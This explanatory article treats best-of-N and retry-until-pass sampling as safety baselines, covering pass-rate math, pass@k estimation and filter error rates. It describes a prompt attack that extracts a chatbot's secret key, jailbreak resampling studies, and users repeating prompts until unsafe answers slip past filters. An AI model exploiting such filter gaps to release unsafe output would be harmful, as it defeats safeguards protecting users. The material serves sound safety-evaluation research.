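# Best-of-N and Retry-Until-Pass Sampling as Baselines for Safer Language Model Decoding

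## What the two sampling strategies are and why they serve as baselines

Best-of-N sampling and retry-until-pass sampling are two ways to get safer answers from a language model without changing it. Both rely on the model often giving different answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N draws several answers and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. Retry-until-pass draws answers one at a time and returns the first that a safety filter accepts. Researchers use both as baselines for more elaborate methods, which try to make the text safer while the model is still generating it.

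### How a model samples an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the tokens' probabilities. A selection rule then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Turning probabilities into text in this way is called decoding. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest selection rule, greedy decoding, in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

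Temperature controls how random that draw is. The sampler divides every logit z by the temperature T before exponentiating:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens could plausibly start an answer: "Sorry", with a logit of 2, and "Sure", with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves them apart, to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 brings them closer, to 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

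Two attempts at the same prompt, where an attempt is one complete answer, can differ greatly because each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that happens to open with "Sure" has quite different probabilities for its later tokens than one that opens with "Sorry".

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this matters for safety. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator), and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across the twenty combinations of temperature and seed, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. At a fixed temperature of 1, changing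 only the seed altered the label for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. Even at temperature zero, where repeated attempts should be identical, the label changed for 4.9% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to floating-point effects in the hardware and noise in the labelling. For most requests the label never changed, and repeated sampling can only help where the answers vary.

The effect of temperature on safety is less settled than its effect on variety. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful answers in models trained to refuse them. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3%, at the highest temperature he tested, though he suspects some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone.

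### The filter, the scorer and the judge

Both strategies need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A safety filter reads the prompt and an attempt, then accepts or rejects the attempt. A scorer gives each attempt a number so that a program can rank them. One model often does both jobs. For example, Meta trained Llama Guard to classify unsafe content. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score, and a cut-off on that probability turns the model into a filter.

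The evaluation also uses a judge, a model or person that determines whether the returned answer was actually unsafe. A deployed system has a filter or a scorer but no judge.

The judge should be a separate model from the filter. If one model did both jobs, retry-until-pass would return only answers that the judge had already approved. Every false acceptance (an unsafe answer that the filter accepts) would then count as a success, and the measured rate of unsafe answers among those that passed would be zero. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) comes close to this arrangement, because the guard model that flags passages for rewriting also supplies the risk score used to compare the method with best-of-10. The method's low scores show that its answers satisfy that guard model, but they don't establish that the answers are safe.

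The overlap can be less direct. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B both to label their scorer's training data and to judge the outputs, so the scorer was in effect trained to predict the judge's verdicts. Every steering method in their comparison used that scorer, so the overlap probably inflates the safety levels more than it distorts the ranking. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by filtering with one classifier and evaluating with another.

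Even with a separate judge, the results depend on which judge is used. Larsen moved to a judge from a different model family, partly to avoid bias towards a related model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with a changed label was 32% under a Llama judge and 27.3% under Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The two procedures

The base model below is the language model that writes the answers, sampled without any safety intervention. Best-of-N runs as follows:

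1. Draw N attempts from the base model, all for the same prompt and with the same settings.
2. Run the scorer on each attempt.
3. Return the attempt with the highest score.

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) write the last step as y* = argmax R(x, yᵢ), where x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th attempt and R is the scorer. The procedure always returns one of the attempts, so if all N are unsafe, it returns the unsafe one with the highest score.

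Retry-until-pass needs a filter instead of a scorer, and N now stands for the most attempts it may make:

1. Draw one attempt from the base model.
2. Run the filter. If it accepts the attempt, return the attempt and stop.
3. If the filter rejects it and fewer than N attempts have gone by, discard it and go back to step 1. The base model never sees the discarded text.
4. If N attempts have failed, return the fallback.

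*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) includes the uncapped form of this loop among its baseline algorithms, calling it outcome-level rejection sampling. Without a cap, the loop may run for a very long time on a prompt where almost nothing passes, so a practical system needs both a value of N and a fallback.

When no sample passes, the system can return a fixed refusal, an error message, or the best-scored failure. A fixed refusal is safe but gives the user no answer. An error message leaves the calling program to handle the failure, and anyone evaluating the system must decide how to count it. The best-scored failure gives the user an answer, but one that the filter has rejected. Welbl and colleagues chose this last option after at most four attempts. Einbinder and colleagues apply the same rule to single tokens by keeping the first candidate whose estimated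 safety clears a threshold, or the highest-rated candidate if none does. If the filter is just a threshold on the scorer's output, retry-until-pass with this fallback returns the same response as best-of-N whenever no sample passes.

A case from Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, shows both procedures. They gave a customer-service chatbot a secret employee key and told it never to disclose any part of it. One attack prompt got the key out of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 20 of 100 tries, making it a borderline prompt that the model usually, but not reliably, resisted. Their filter ran a language model six times, and each run read the exchange and voted on it. The filter rejected an attempt if four or more runs voted against it.

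Suppose that the base model would produce the following four attempts in this order. The votes are invented for illustration.

| Attempt | Content | Votes in favour | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the first letter of the key | 1 of 6 | Rejects |
| B | Refuses flatly | 6 of 6 | Accepts |
| C | Refuses, and offers to pass the customer to a representative | 5 of 6 | Accepts |
| D | Gives the length of the key | 3 of 6 | Accepts wrongly |

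Retry-until-pass draws A, rejects it, then draws B and returns it without generating C or D. Best-of-4 draws all four, scores each by its votes in favour, and also returns B, after twice as many attempts. If D had come up first, retry-until-pass would have returned it and leaked information about the key, while best-of-4 would still have returned B. But best-of-N also chooses by score among safe answers, so here it returns B over C, which has one vote fewer but is more useful to a genuine customer.

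In the real experiment, Watts and Sokol ran the retry loop without a cap until the filter had approved 1,000 answers, which took 1,137 drafts. The filter rejected 137 drafts, only one of them wrongly, but 32 of the approved answers were unsafe. So about 15% of the drafts were unsafe, compared with 3.2% of the approved answers. The loop needed only 14% more drafts than answers, but it also required six checks on every draft. The experiment covers a single prompt and a single secret, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting how filters perform elsewhere.

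### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple reference method that researchers run alongside a new one to find out what the new one adds. Unmodified sampling is too weak a baseline for a method that steers generation with a scorer, because such a method will probably beat a model with no safety intervention. Anyone with that scorer could also draw ten answers and keep the highest-scoring one, so the new method has to beat that to justify its added complexity.

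Research on AI agents (systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps) shows why complex methods should be compared with simple baselines. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) introduced three simple baseline agents that beat many of the leading complex designs on HumanEval, a programming test, at much lower cost. *VRL-Bench* (2026) compares methods that help agents learn from failed trials with plain retrying, which keeps no memory of the failures, so that any gain over retrying has to come from the learning and not from the extra tries.

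In safety research, Qiu and colleagues call best-of-N the most basic method of its kind, yet it beat two more sophisticated search methods in their tests. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) includes best-of-eight in its evaluation of a new method for diffusion language models, which refine a stretch of text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Einbinder and colleagues, however, compare their method with unmodified sampling and three other steering methods, but not with either strategy applied to whole answers. Their results therefore don't show whether ranking a handful of complete answers with the same scorer would have worked as well.

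Part of the appeal of the two strategies is that almost anyone can run them, because they need neither retraining nor access to the model's internals. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places best-of-N among the techniques that leave the model's weights fixed, so a user can swap in a new base model or scorer. Welleck and colleagues note that methods working token by token generally require the logits or probabilities, whereas methods that work on whole answers can treat the model as a black box. A customer who can reach a model only through a paid interface can therefore still use both baselines.

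The attempts are also independent, so a failed attempt cannot influence the next one. This mainly helps with analysis, because the probability of success after any number of tries can be calculated from the probability of success on one. It also lets best-of-N generate all its attempts at the same time.

Any comparison with these baselines has to measure how safe the returned answers are, how useful they are, and how much time or compute they take to produce. The usual measure of safety on adversarial prompts is the attack success rate, the share of such prompts that end in an answer the judge labels unsafe. A system that refuses everything would score well on this measure alone. Ji and colleagues report the share of answers whose accumulated harm score stays within a fixed budget, the average helpfulness rating given by a model, and the seconds taken per answer. The helpfulness ratings showed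 that one rival method's answers were safe largely because they were very short.

Researchers compare three broad kinds of methods against the two baselines. Token reweighting makes next tokens that lead towards safe text more probable and the others less probable. Search over partial answers keeps several unfinished answers, scores them at intervals and extends only the most promising. Rollback methods check the text as it is generated and, when the latest stretch fails, erase and regenerate it.

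Many of these methods have to rate unfinished text. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that small errors in these ratings can compound over a long answer when a method relies on them at every token. Outcome-level rejection sampling avoids this problem because it samples whole answers and rates only those, but in the worst case it needs exponentially more computation than a token-level method with accurate ratings.

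## How the chance of passing the filter grows with the number of attempts

Both strategies can return an accepted answer only if at least one attempt passes the filter. The chance of this depends on the number of attempts and on the pass rate s, the probability that the filter accepts a single attempt at a given prompt. Filters sometimes accept unsafe answers, so passing the filter doesn't prove that an answer is safe.

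### The pass curve for one prompt

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − s. Because the attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − s)², and all N fail with probability (1 − s)^N. In every other case at least one attempt passes, so

probability of at least one pass in N attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^N

| Attempts (N) | s = 0.8 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
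| 2 | 96% | 36% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59% | 18.5% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 83% | 34% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 97% | 56% |
| 32 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 81% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 96% |

Each extra attempt multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − s, where s is the pass rate of a single attempt. An attempt removes four fifths of the remaining failures when s is 0.8, but only a twentieth when s is 0.05. A system that has to pass 99% of the time needs 3 attempts at a pass rate of 0.8, 21 at 0.2 and 90 at 0.05. For small s, the number is roughly 4.6 divided by s, so halving the pass rate doubles the attempts needed.

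Watts and Sokol's customer-service chatbot was at the easy end of this range. Its pass rate was about 0.88, so with a cap of three attempts, fewer than 2 requests in 1,000 would have reached the fallback.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of passing. If a loop shows the model its rejected draft or the reason for the rejection, the pass rate changes from one attempt to the next and the table no longer applies.

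### Why the two strategies match under a pass/fail score

Best-of-N and retry-until-pass return each possible answer with the same probability if the scorer gives 1 to attempts that the filter accepts and 0 to those it rejects. This assumes that best-of-N picks at random among the attempts tied for the highest score, and that retry-until-pass returns its last attempt if all N fail.

Under these rules, both strategies return an acceptable answer whenever at least one of the N attempts passes, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Retry-until-pass returns the first attempt that passes, while best-of-N returns a random one of those that pass. Neither choice depends on the content of the passing answers, so both strategies return acceptable answers in the same proportions as the base model writes them. Likewise, when no attempt passes, each returns a random draw from the base model's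 unacceptable answers.

If p(y) is the probability that the base model writes answer y on one attempt, then both strategies return y with probability

- p(y) × [1 − (1 − s)^N] / s, if the filter accepts y
- p(y) × (1 − s)^(N − 1), if the filter rejects y

Suppose the base model refuses a request 60% of the time, gives a safe and useful answer 20% of the time, and gives an unsafe answer that the filter rejects the other 20% of the time. With four attempts, both strategies return a refusal 74.9% of the time, the useful answer 25.0% of the time and the unsafe answer 0.16% of the time. Raising N makes the unsafe answer rarer, but the ratio of refusals to useful answers stays at three to one.

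Best-of-N and retry-until-pass match only in some set-ups. Breaking ties by length would make best-of-N favour longer or shorter answers. A graded score would also make the two differ, because best-of-N would rank the accepted answers, as it did when it preferred the flat refusal in the chatbot example. If one system falls back on a fixed refusal and the other on a failed attempt, they differ on the prompts where nothing passes. When none of this applies, a researcher who has only a pass/fail filter learns nothing about answer quality by running both baselines. They then differ only in the number of attempts, because retry-until-pass can stop early.

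### When prompts have different pass rates

Pass rates can vary widely between prompts in the same benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on a single attempt. In ten attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the first problem, but it would solve the second 84% of the time and the third only 5% of the time.

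Refusals vary in a similar way. Larsen sorted his harmful requests into categories by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. He suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

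Variation in the failure rate between prompts has a large effect on retries. If the filter rejects 20% of attempts on average, and every prompt has that same failure rate, then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of prompts will still have no accepted answer after four attempts.

Now let the failure rate differ between prompts, following a Beta distribution. This is a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two parameters that set the shape. Beta(0.2, 0.8) also has an average of 20%, but it puts most prompts near one end or the other. About 59% of prompts fail on less than a tenth of attempts, while about 4% fail on more than nine tenths. The share of prompts still failing after four attempts is the average of the failure rate raised to the fourth power, which for this distribution is

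0.2 × (1.2 / 2) × (2.2 / 3) × (3.2 / 4) = 0.0704

or 7.0%, more than forty times the figure for identical prompts.

| Attempts | Still failing if all prompts are alike | Still failing under Beta(0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 4.1% |
| 16 | less than one in a billion | 2.4% |

The gap opens because easy prompts pass early, so the prompts still being retried tend to be harder. In the Beta example, the first attempt passes 80% of the time. When all earlier attempts have failed, the second passes 40% of the time, the third 27%, and the fourth 20%. The attempts at any one prompt are independent and its pass rate stays the same, but each failure makes it more likely that the prompt is a hard one.

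### Why the average falls as a power of N

For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N. In the Beta example, the average of this chance over prompts shrinks much more slowly, roughly as N^(−0.8). Doubling N divides the share of prompts still failing by about 1.7, and cutting that share to a tenth takes about 18 times as many attempts.

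Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found this kind of slow improvement in mathematics and programming. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any answer was correct. On CodeContests, a dataset of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the average success rate of 0.02%, the formula for a single prompt would predict about 86% with 10,000 attempts. For most models and tasks, they could fit the logarithm of the share solved with a power of the number of attempts, though a few curves fit poorly.

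Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how exponential improvement on each problem could produce a power law in the average. They used the mathematics data from Brown and colleagues and data from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who had repeatedly tried to jailbreak several models, that is, to get harmful answers past their safety training. In both datasets, performance on each problem or prompt improved exponentially, as the formula predicts. The power law came from the distribution of success rates across problems, especially how many had rates close to zero.

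After N attempts, a prompt with a pass rate per attempt well above 1/N has almost certainly passed, while one with a pass rate well below 1/N probably has not. The share of prompts still failing is therefore roughly the share with pass rates below 1/N. Doubling N halves this threshold, so the gain depends on how many prompts have pass rates between 1/(2N) and 1/N.

Schaeffer and colleagues show that if the density of prompts near s = 0 is proportional to s^(b − 1), for some positive b, then for large N the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls in proportion to N^(−b). Once most prompts have passed, that quantity almost equals the share still failing. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a power law in the average implies a density of this form. In the Beta example, b is 0.8. A smaller b means that more prompts have s near zero and that retries help more slowly.

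Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation also accounts for an exception found by Hughes and colleagues, whose attack on Llama 3 8B had a success rate that rose faster than any power law allows. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so no large group of near-impossible prompts was there to slow the rise in the average success rate. Retries should likewise work quickly on a safety benchmark where no prompt has a very low pass rate.

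A prompt with a pass rate of exactly zero never passes, because 1 − (1 − 0)^N is zero for every N. If 2% of prompts are like this, the share still failing can never drop below 2%. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem, but real samplers often rule some texts out. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used nucleus sampling, which drops the least probable tokens at each step, in their case those outside the top 95% of the probability. A filter can also cause a zero pass rate by rejecting every answer to a prompt because of words in the prompt itself.

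It is hard to distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one by experiment. The Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. For any one problem, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The difference hardly matters for a system that stops after four or sixteen attempts, which needs a good fallback for such prompts either way.

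### When a user does the retrying

The same arithmetic works against safety when a user repeats a prompt until the model gives an unsafe answer. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing an unsafe answer, a user who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A retry loop inside the system makes an unsafe answer less likely on each call, but the user can call the system again, and every call is another chance for the filter to accept an unsafe answer.

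*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained a baseline version and a backtracking version of each on the same data. When its answer starts to go wrong, a backtracking model can produce a special reset token and write a new answer, and the system discards the old one. The researchers sampled answers to 1,033 safety-test prompts at a temperature of 1 and used Llama Guard 2 to label each answer safe or unsafe. They then counted the prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer in ten samples.

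The table compares their results with what the formula would predict if every prompt had the model's average unsafe rate.

| Model | Unsafe in one draw | At least one unsafe in ten, if prompts were alike | At least one unsafe in ten, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, baseline | 25.2% | 94.5% | over 80% |
| Gemma, backtracking | 7.6% | 54.6% | 39% |
| Llama, baseline | 14.4% | 78.9% | 66% |
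| Llama, backtracking | 2.8% | 24.7% | 16% |

The prediction is too high in all four cases, as expected if the rate of unsafe answers varies between prompts. Unsafe answers concentrate on some of the prompts, so ten draws produce at least one unsafe answer on fewer prompts than the average rate suggests. This concentration also makes a retry loop less effective, because it fails repeatedly on the prompts that produce many unsafe answers.

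As a rough estimate, if unsafe rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 25.2%, and 80% of prompts get at least one unsafe answer in ten draws, about 2.4% of prompts would get four unsafe answers out of four. If every prompt had the same unsafe rate, only 0.4% would. The 2.4% is uncertain because it depends on prompts that nearly always get unsafe answers, whereas the ten-draw figure mostly reflects prompts that rarely do, and only the assumed shape of the distribution connects the two.

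### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

Nobody knows the true pass rate of a prompt, so researchers have to estimate the curve from a limited number of attempts. The obvious way to find the chance of passing within k attempts is to run k attempts on each prompt and count the prompts with at least one pass. This is correct on average, but it is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead record a larger number n, count the c attempts that passed, and calculate

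estimated chance of passing within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain only failures. If a group that large cannot be formed from the failures, the fraction is zero. Averaging the estimate over prompts gives the figure for a whole benchmark, which researchers on code generation call pass@k.

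Suppose that 3 of 10 recorded attempts passed and the retry loop allows 4. There are 210 ways to choose 4 attempts from 10, and 35 of them use only the 7 failures. The estimated chance that at least one of the 4 attempts passes is 1 − 35/210, or 83.3%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average. All k attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − s)^k, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − s)^k. Subtracting this expected share from 1 gives the pass curve.

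Averaging the per-attempt pass rate s over all prompts and putting the result into 1 − (1 − s)^k overstates the share that pass within k attempts when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose one prompt always passes and another never does. Their average pass rate is 0.5, so the formula predicts that 93.75% will pass within four attempts, but the true share is 50% for any number of attempts. The formula overestimates because it gives diminishing returns as s rises, so a pass rate above the average adds less to the chance of success than a pass rate equally far below the average removes.

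The second shortcut, applying the formula separately to each prompt's measured pass rate, understates success. In the example with 3 passes out of 10, it gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76.0%, instead of 83.3%. The measured rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and because of the same diminishing returns, the overestimates raise the result less than the underestimates lower it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, a result about averages of curved functions that also explains the first error. Chen and colleagues found that some of the shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k.

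*Few Trials, Many Metrics* also uses the recorded attempts to estimate the probability that all k attempts pass. The estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of recorded attempts and c is the number that passed. If 9 of 10 recorded attempts passed, any five of the ten include at least one pass, so the estimated chance that a retry loop succeeds within five attempts is 100%. But the estimated chance that all five pass is only 50%, so a user who makes five separate draws from the base model would see at least one failure half the time.

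Neither estimate works when k is larger than n. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, analyzes the worst-case error and concludes that recording two to four times k attempts per problem is enough. By that rule, evaluating a retry loop capped at 4 attempts takes 8 to 16 recorded attempts per prompt. Chen and colleagues recorded 200 attempts and reported results for k up to 100.

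The attempts must be independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises treating n as the number of test cases run on a single program, which measures something else. A similar mistake in a safety evaluation would be to count the six votes in Watts and Sokol's filter as six attempts, when all six check the same attempt.

Predicting results beyond the recorded attempts requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the measured success rates and use it to predict how the average will improve. On synthetic data, this recovered the power-law exponent with 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting a line to the averaged results. But in 100 attempts, prompts with pass rates of 0.5% and 0.005% will often both have no passes, and these prompts determine how the curve behaves for large N. *Efficient Prediction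 of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a Beta fit that sorts the measured rates into bins can be biased downwards, because the bins are wider for small values.

### Why retries need a temperature above zero

At temperature zero, a second attempt should repeat the first word for word, so each prompt's pass rate is either 0 or 1. The formula still holds, but it gives a flat curve because retrying doesn't change the chance of passing. Restarting the random generator with the same seed before each attempt has the same effect at any temperature.

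Larsen found some changed labels at this setting, but for Qwen 2.5 7B he traced at least 9 of the 81 changes to the judge alone. A retry loop that relied on this variation would mostly produce copies of an answer the filter had already rejected.

Raising the temperature makes the attempts differ, but it can also make each one worse. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. In safety tests by Zhang and colleagues, moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 raised the unsafe rate from 10.8% to 25.2% for the baseline Gemma model and from 5.2% to 14.4% for the baseline Llama model. A loop that samples these models at temperature 1 therefore starts from a lower pass rate, and its first retries only make up for that difference. The unsafe rate rose much less for the backtracking versions, from 6.1% to 7.6% for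 Gemma and from 1.5% to 2.8% for Llama. Larsen's lowest compliance rate came at temperature 1, so a higher temperature does not always make attempts worse, and anyone setting up a retry loop should measure the pass rate at the temperature the loop will use.

### A retry loop in a video game

In OK Feather's comic game *JOBifAI*, the player submits an AI-generated portfolio to a studio and then tries to talk their way into a job there. A language model reads what the player types, chooses one of several outcomes and writes a sentence describing it. Players can type anything, and the developers found that many calls to the model failed, so they tried each call up to three times.

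ZenML's *Implementing Effective Safety Filters in a Game-Based LLM Application* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the developers' own account, lists a success rate of about 75% after one attempt, 90% after two and 99% after three. But it also attributes the 99% to "three retries", which would mean four attempts. The developers described these numbers as impressions from playtesting, not measurements.

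If every call had a pass rate of 0.75, the formula would give 93.8% after two attempts and 98.4% after three, close to what they reported. The success rates of the individual retries fit less well. According to their figures, the second attempt succeeded for 60% of the calls that had failed once, and the third for 90% of those that had failed twice. Variation between prompts should make each retry less successful than the one before, so the jump from 60% to 90% more likely comes from rounding and guesswork than from how the game's calls behave.

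These figures also cover more than safety. A call failed if the model returned badly formed data, if the data did not fit the structure the game expected, or if the provider's safety filter rejected the request. The interface returned the same error code for safety rejections and badly formed data, so the game could not distinguish them. Retrying may well fix a formatting mistake, but if the filter rejected a request because of what the player typed, it may reject every retry. The 99% is therefore a success rate for the whole loop, and ZenML gives no separate figure for requests the safety filter had rejected.

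## What a pass means when the filter makes mistakes

The pass curve counts every accepted answer as a success, including unsafe ones the filter lets through. The unsafe share of accepted answers depends on the filter's error rates and on how often the base model writes something unsafe. For a single prompt, the number of attempts affects how many unsafe answers are released, but not the unsafe share.

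### The unsafe share of accepted answers

Take one prompt, and let b be the share of the base model's attempts that are unsafe. Let a_b be the probability that the filter accepts an unsafe (bad) attempt, and a_g the probability that it accepts a safe (good) one. The pass rate covers both kinds:

s = b·a_b + (1 − b)·a_g

Retry-until-pass returns attempt number j only if the filter rejected the j − 1 attempts before it, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(j − 1). Attempt j is then unsafe and accepted with probability b·a_b. Multiplying the two and adding up over all N attempts gives

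probability of returning an unsafe accepted answer = (b·a_b / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The part in square brackets is the pass curve, and dividing by it leaves

unsafe share of accepted answers = b·a_b / (b·a_b + (1 − b)·a_g)

The formula does not depend on N, so an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is exactly as likely to be unsafe as one accepted on the first, provided that both answer the same prompt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for correct answers rather than unsafe ones. The formula also holds for best-of-N with a pass/fail score, because best-of-N then returns the same answers as retry-until-pass. A graded scorer makes a different kind of error, which depends on the top of its score range.

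Equivalently, the filter multiplies the odds of unsafe to safe answers, initially b to 1 − b, by a_b / a_g. The unsafe share of accepted answers depends on the filter only through this ratio. A stricter filter that accepts half as many unsafe answers and half as many safe ones leaves the share unchanged and roughly doubles the number of attempts.

The share of accepted answers that are unsafe also depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose a filter accepts 18.4% of unsafe attempts and 95.3% of safe ones. On a prompt where 1% of attempts are unsafe, about 0.2% of the accepted answers are unsafe. On a prompt where 90% of attempts are unsafe, the figure is 63%. So a user can't judge how far to trust a particular pass from the filter's accuracy on a test set alone.

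### More attempts release more unsafe answers

Retrying produces answers to some prompts that would otherwise get none, and some of those answers are unsafe. Suppose 80% of the base model's attempts at a prompt are unsafe, and the filter accepts 10% of the unsafe attempts and 90% of the safe ones. Then 26% of attempts pass.

| Attempts allowed | Safe answer | Unsafe accepted answer | Nothing passes | Unsafe in total, if the fallback is the last failed attempt |
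|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 8.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 13.9% | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 21.5% | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 8 | 63.0% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 68.7% | 30.5% | 0.8% | 31.3% |

In every row, 30.8% of accepted answers are unsafe. The share of requests that end in an unsafe accepted answer starts at 8% and rises towards a limit of 30.8%.

Whether retries make the system safer therefore depends on what it does when no attempt passes. If it refuses, every extra attempt increases the chance of an unsafe answer, and a single attempt is the safest setting short of refusing everything. If it returns a failed attempt, retries help because they replace answers that are nearly always unsafe with answers that are unsafe 30.8% of the time. As N grows, the unsafe rate rises toward 30.8% in the first system and falls toward it in the second, so results reported only at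 a large N would hardly show the difference.

### The password filter, worked through

Every quantity in the formula has been measured for Watts and Sokol's chatbot, which had to keep an employee key secret. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, so the numbers are dated, but the method still applies to newer models.

To set up their filter, Watts and Sokol generated 50 drafts, of which 11 revealed something about the key, so they estimated b at 0.22. They then ran 50 independent checks on each draft. In each check, one model call reasoned about the draft and a second reduced that reasoning to yes or no. The checks approved unsafe drafts 18.4% of the time and safe ones 95.3% of the time. With a single check as the filter, the formula gives an unsafe share of 5.2%.

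Their actual filter took several votes. Suppose it runs v checks and rejects a draft that gets d or more disapprovals. If each check approves the draft with probability a, the draft passes when there are at most d − 1 disapprovals:

chance of passing = Σ C(v, i) × (1 − a)^i × a^(v − i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

With six checks and rejection at four disapprovals, a draft needs at least three approvals. An unsafe draft gets them with probability 8.0%, and a safe one with probability 99.99%. These take the place of a_b and a_g:

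unsafe share = (0.22 × 0.080) / (0.22 × 0.080 + 0.78 × 0.9999) = 2.2%

A check used 1.41 times as much compute as a draft, so one draft with its six checks used as much as 1 + 6 × 1.41 = 9.46 plain generations. The pass rate is 0.798, so the loop needs an average of 1 / 0.798 ≈ 1.25 drafts per accepted answer, or the compute of about 11.9 plain generations.

The formulas printed in the paper differ from these. They appear to count approvals where the rule counts disapprovals, and the cost formula divides by one minus the pass rate instead of the pass rate. The printed formula for the unsafe share would give about 99%, while the corrected version gives the 2.2% that Watts and Sokol report, so the error is probably in the printing and not in their calculations.

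### Why the votes caught fewer unsafe drafts than predicted

In the trial, 3.2% of the accepted answers were unsafe. The prediction of 2.2% was close only because two larger errors partly cancelled out.

| | Simple model | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of drafts | 22% | 14.8% |
| Unsafe drafts that passed | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| Safe drafts that passed | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Unsafe share of accepted answers | 2.2% | 3.2% |

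The base model wrote fewer unsafe drafts than expected, but the shortfall is within the sampling error of an estimate from 50 drafts. But the filter passed 32 of the 168 unsafe drafts, more than twice the predicted rate. Given the true share of unsafe drafts, the simple model would have predicted 1.4%.

Under the simple model, every unsafe draft has the same 18.4% chance of approval on each check. In practice, checks may nearly always catch a draft that states the first letter of the key and nearly always miss one that gives a subtler hint. Suppose 15% of unsafe drafts have a 90% chance of approval on each check, and the rest have about a 6% chance. The average is still 18.4%, but drafts in the first group almost always get the three approvals they need. About 15% of unsafe drafts therefore pass the six-vote filter, compared with 8% under the simple model.

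Adding votes doesn't solve this. In the invented example, the unsafe share stays near 4% under majority voting, however many votes the filter takes. Requiring all six checks to approve would lower the share only to 2.9%, and the filter would reject a quarter of the safe drafts.

Watts and Sokol anticipated the problem with their second model, which gives each of the 50 drafts its own measured approval rate and averages over the drafts. It predicted 4.2%, which is within the 95% interval of about 2.3% to 4.5% around the trial result. The simple model predicted 2.2%, just below that interval.

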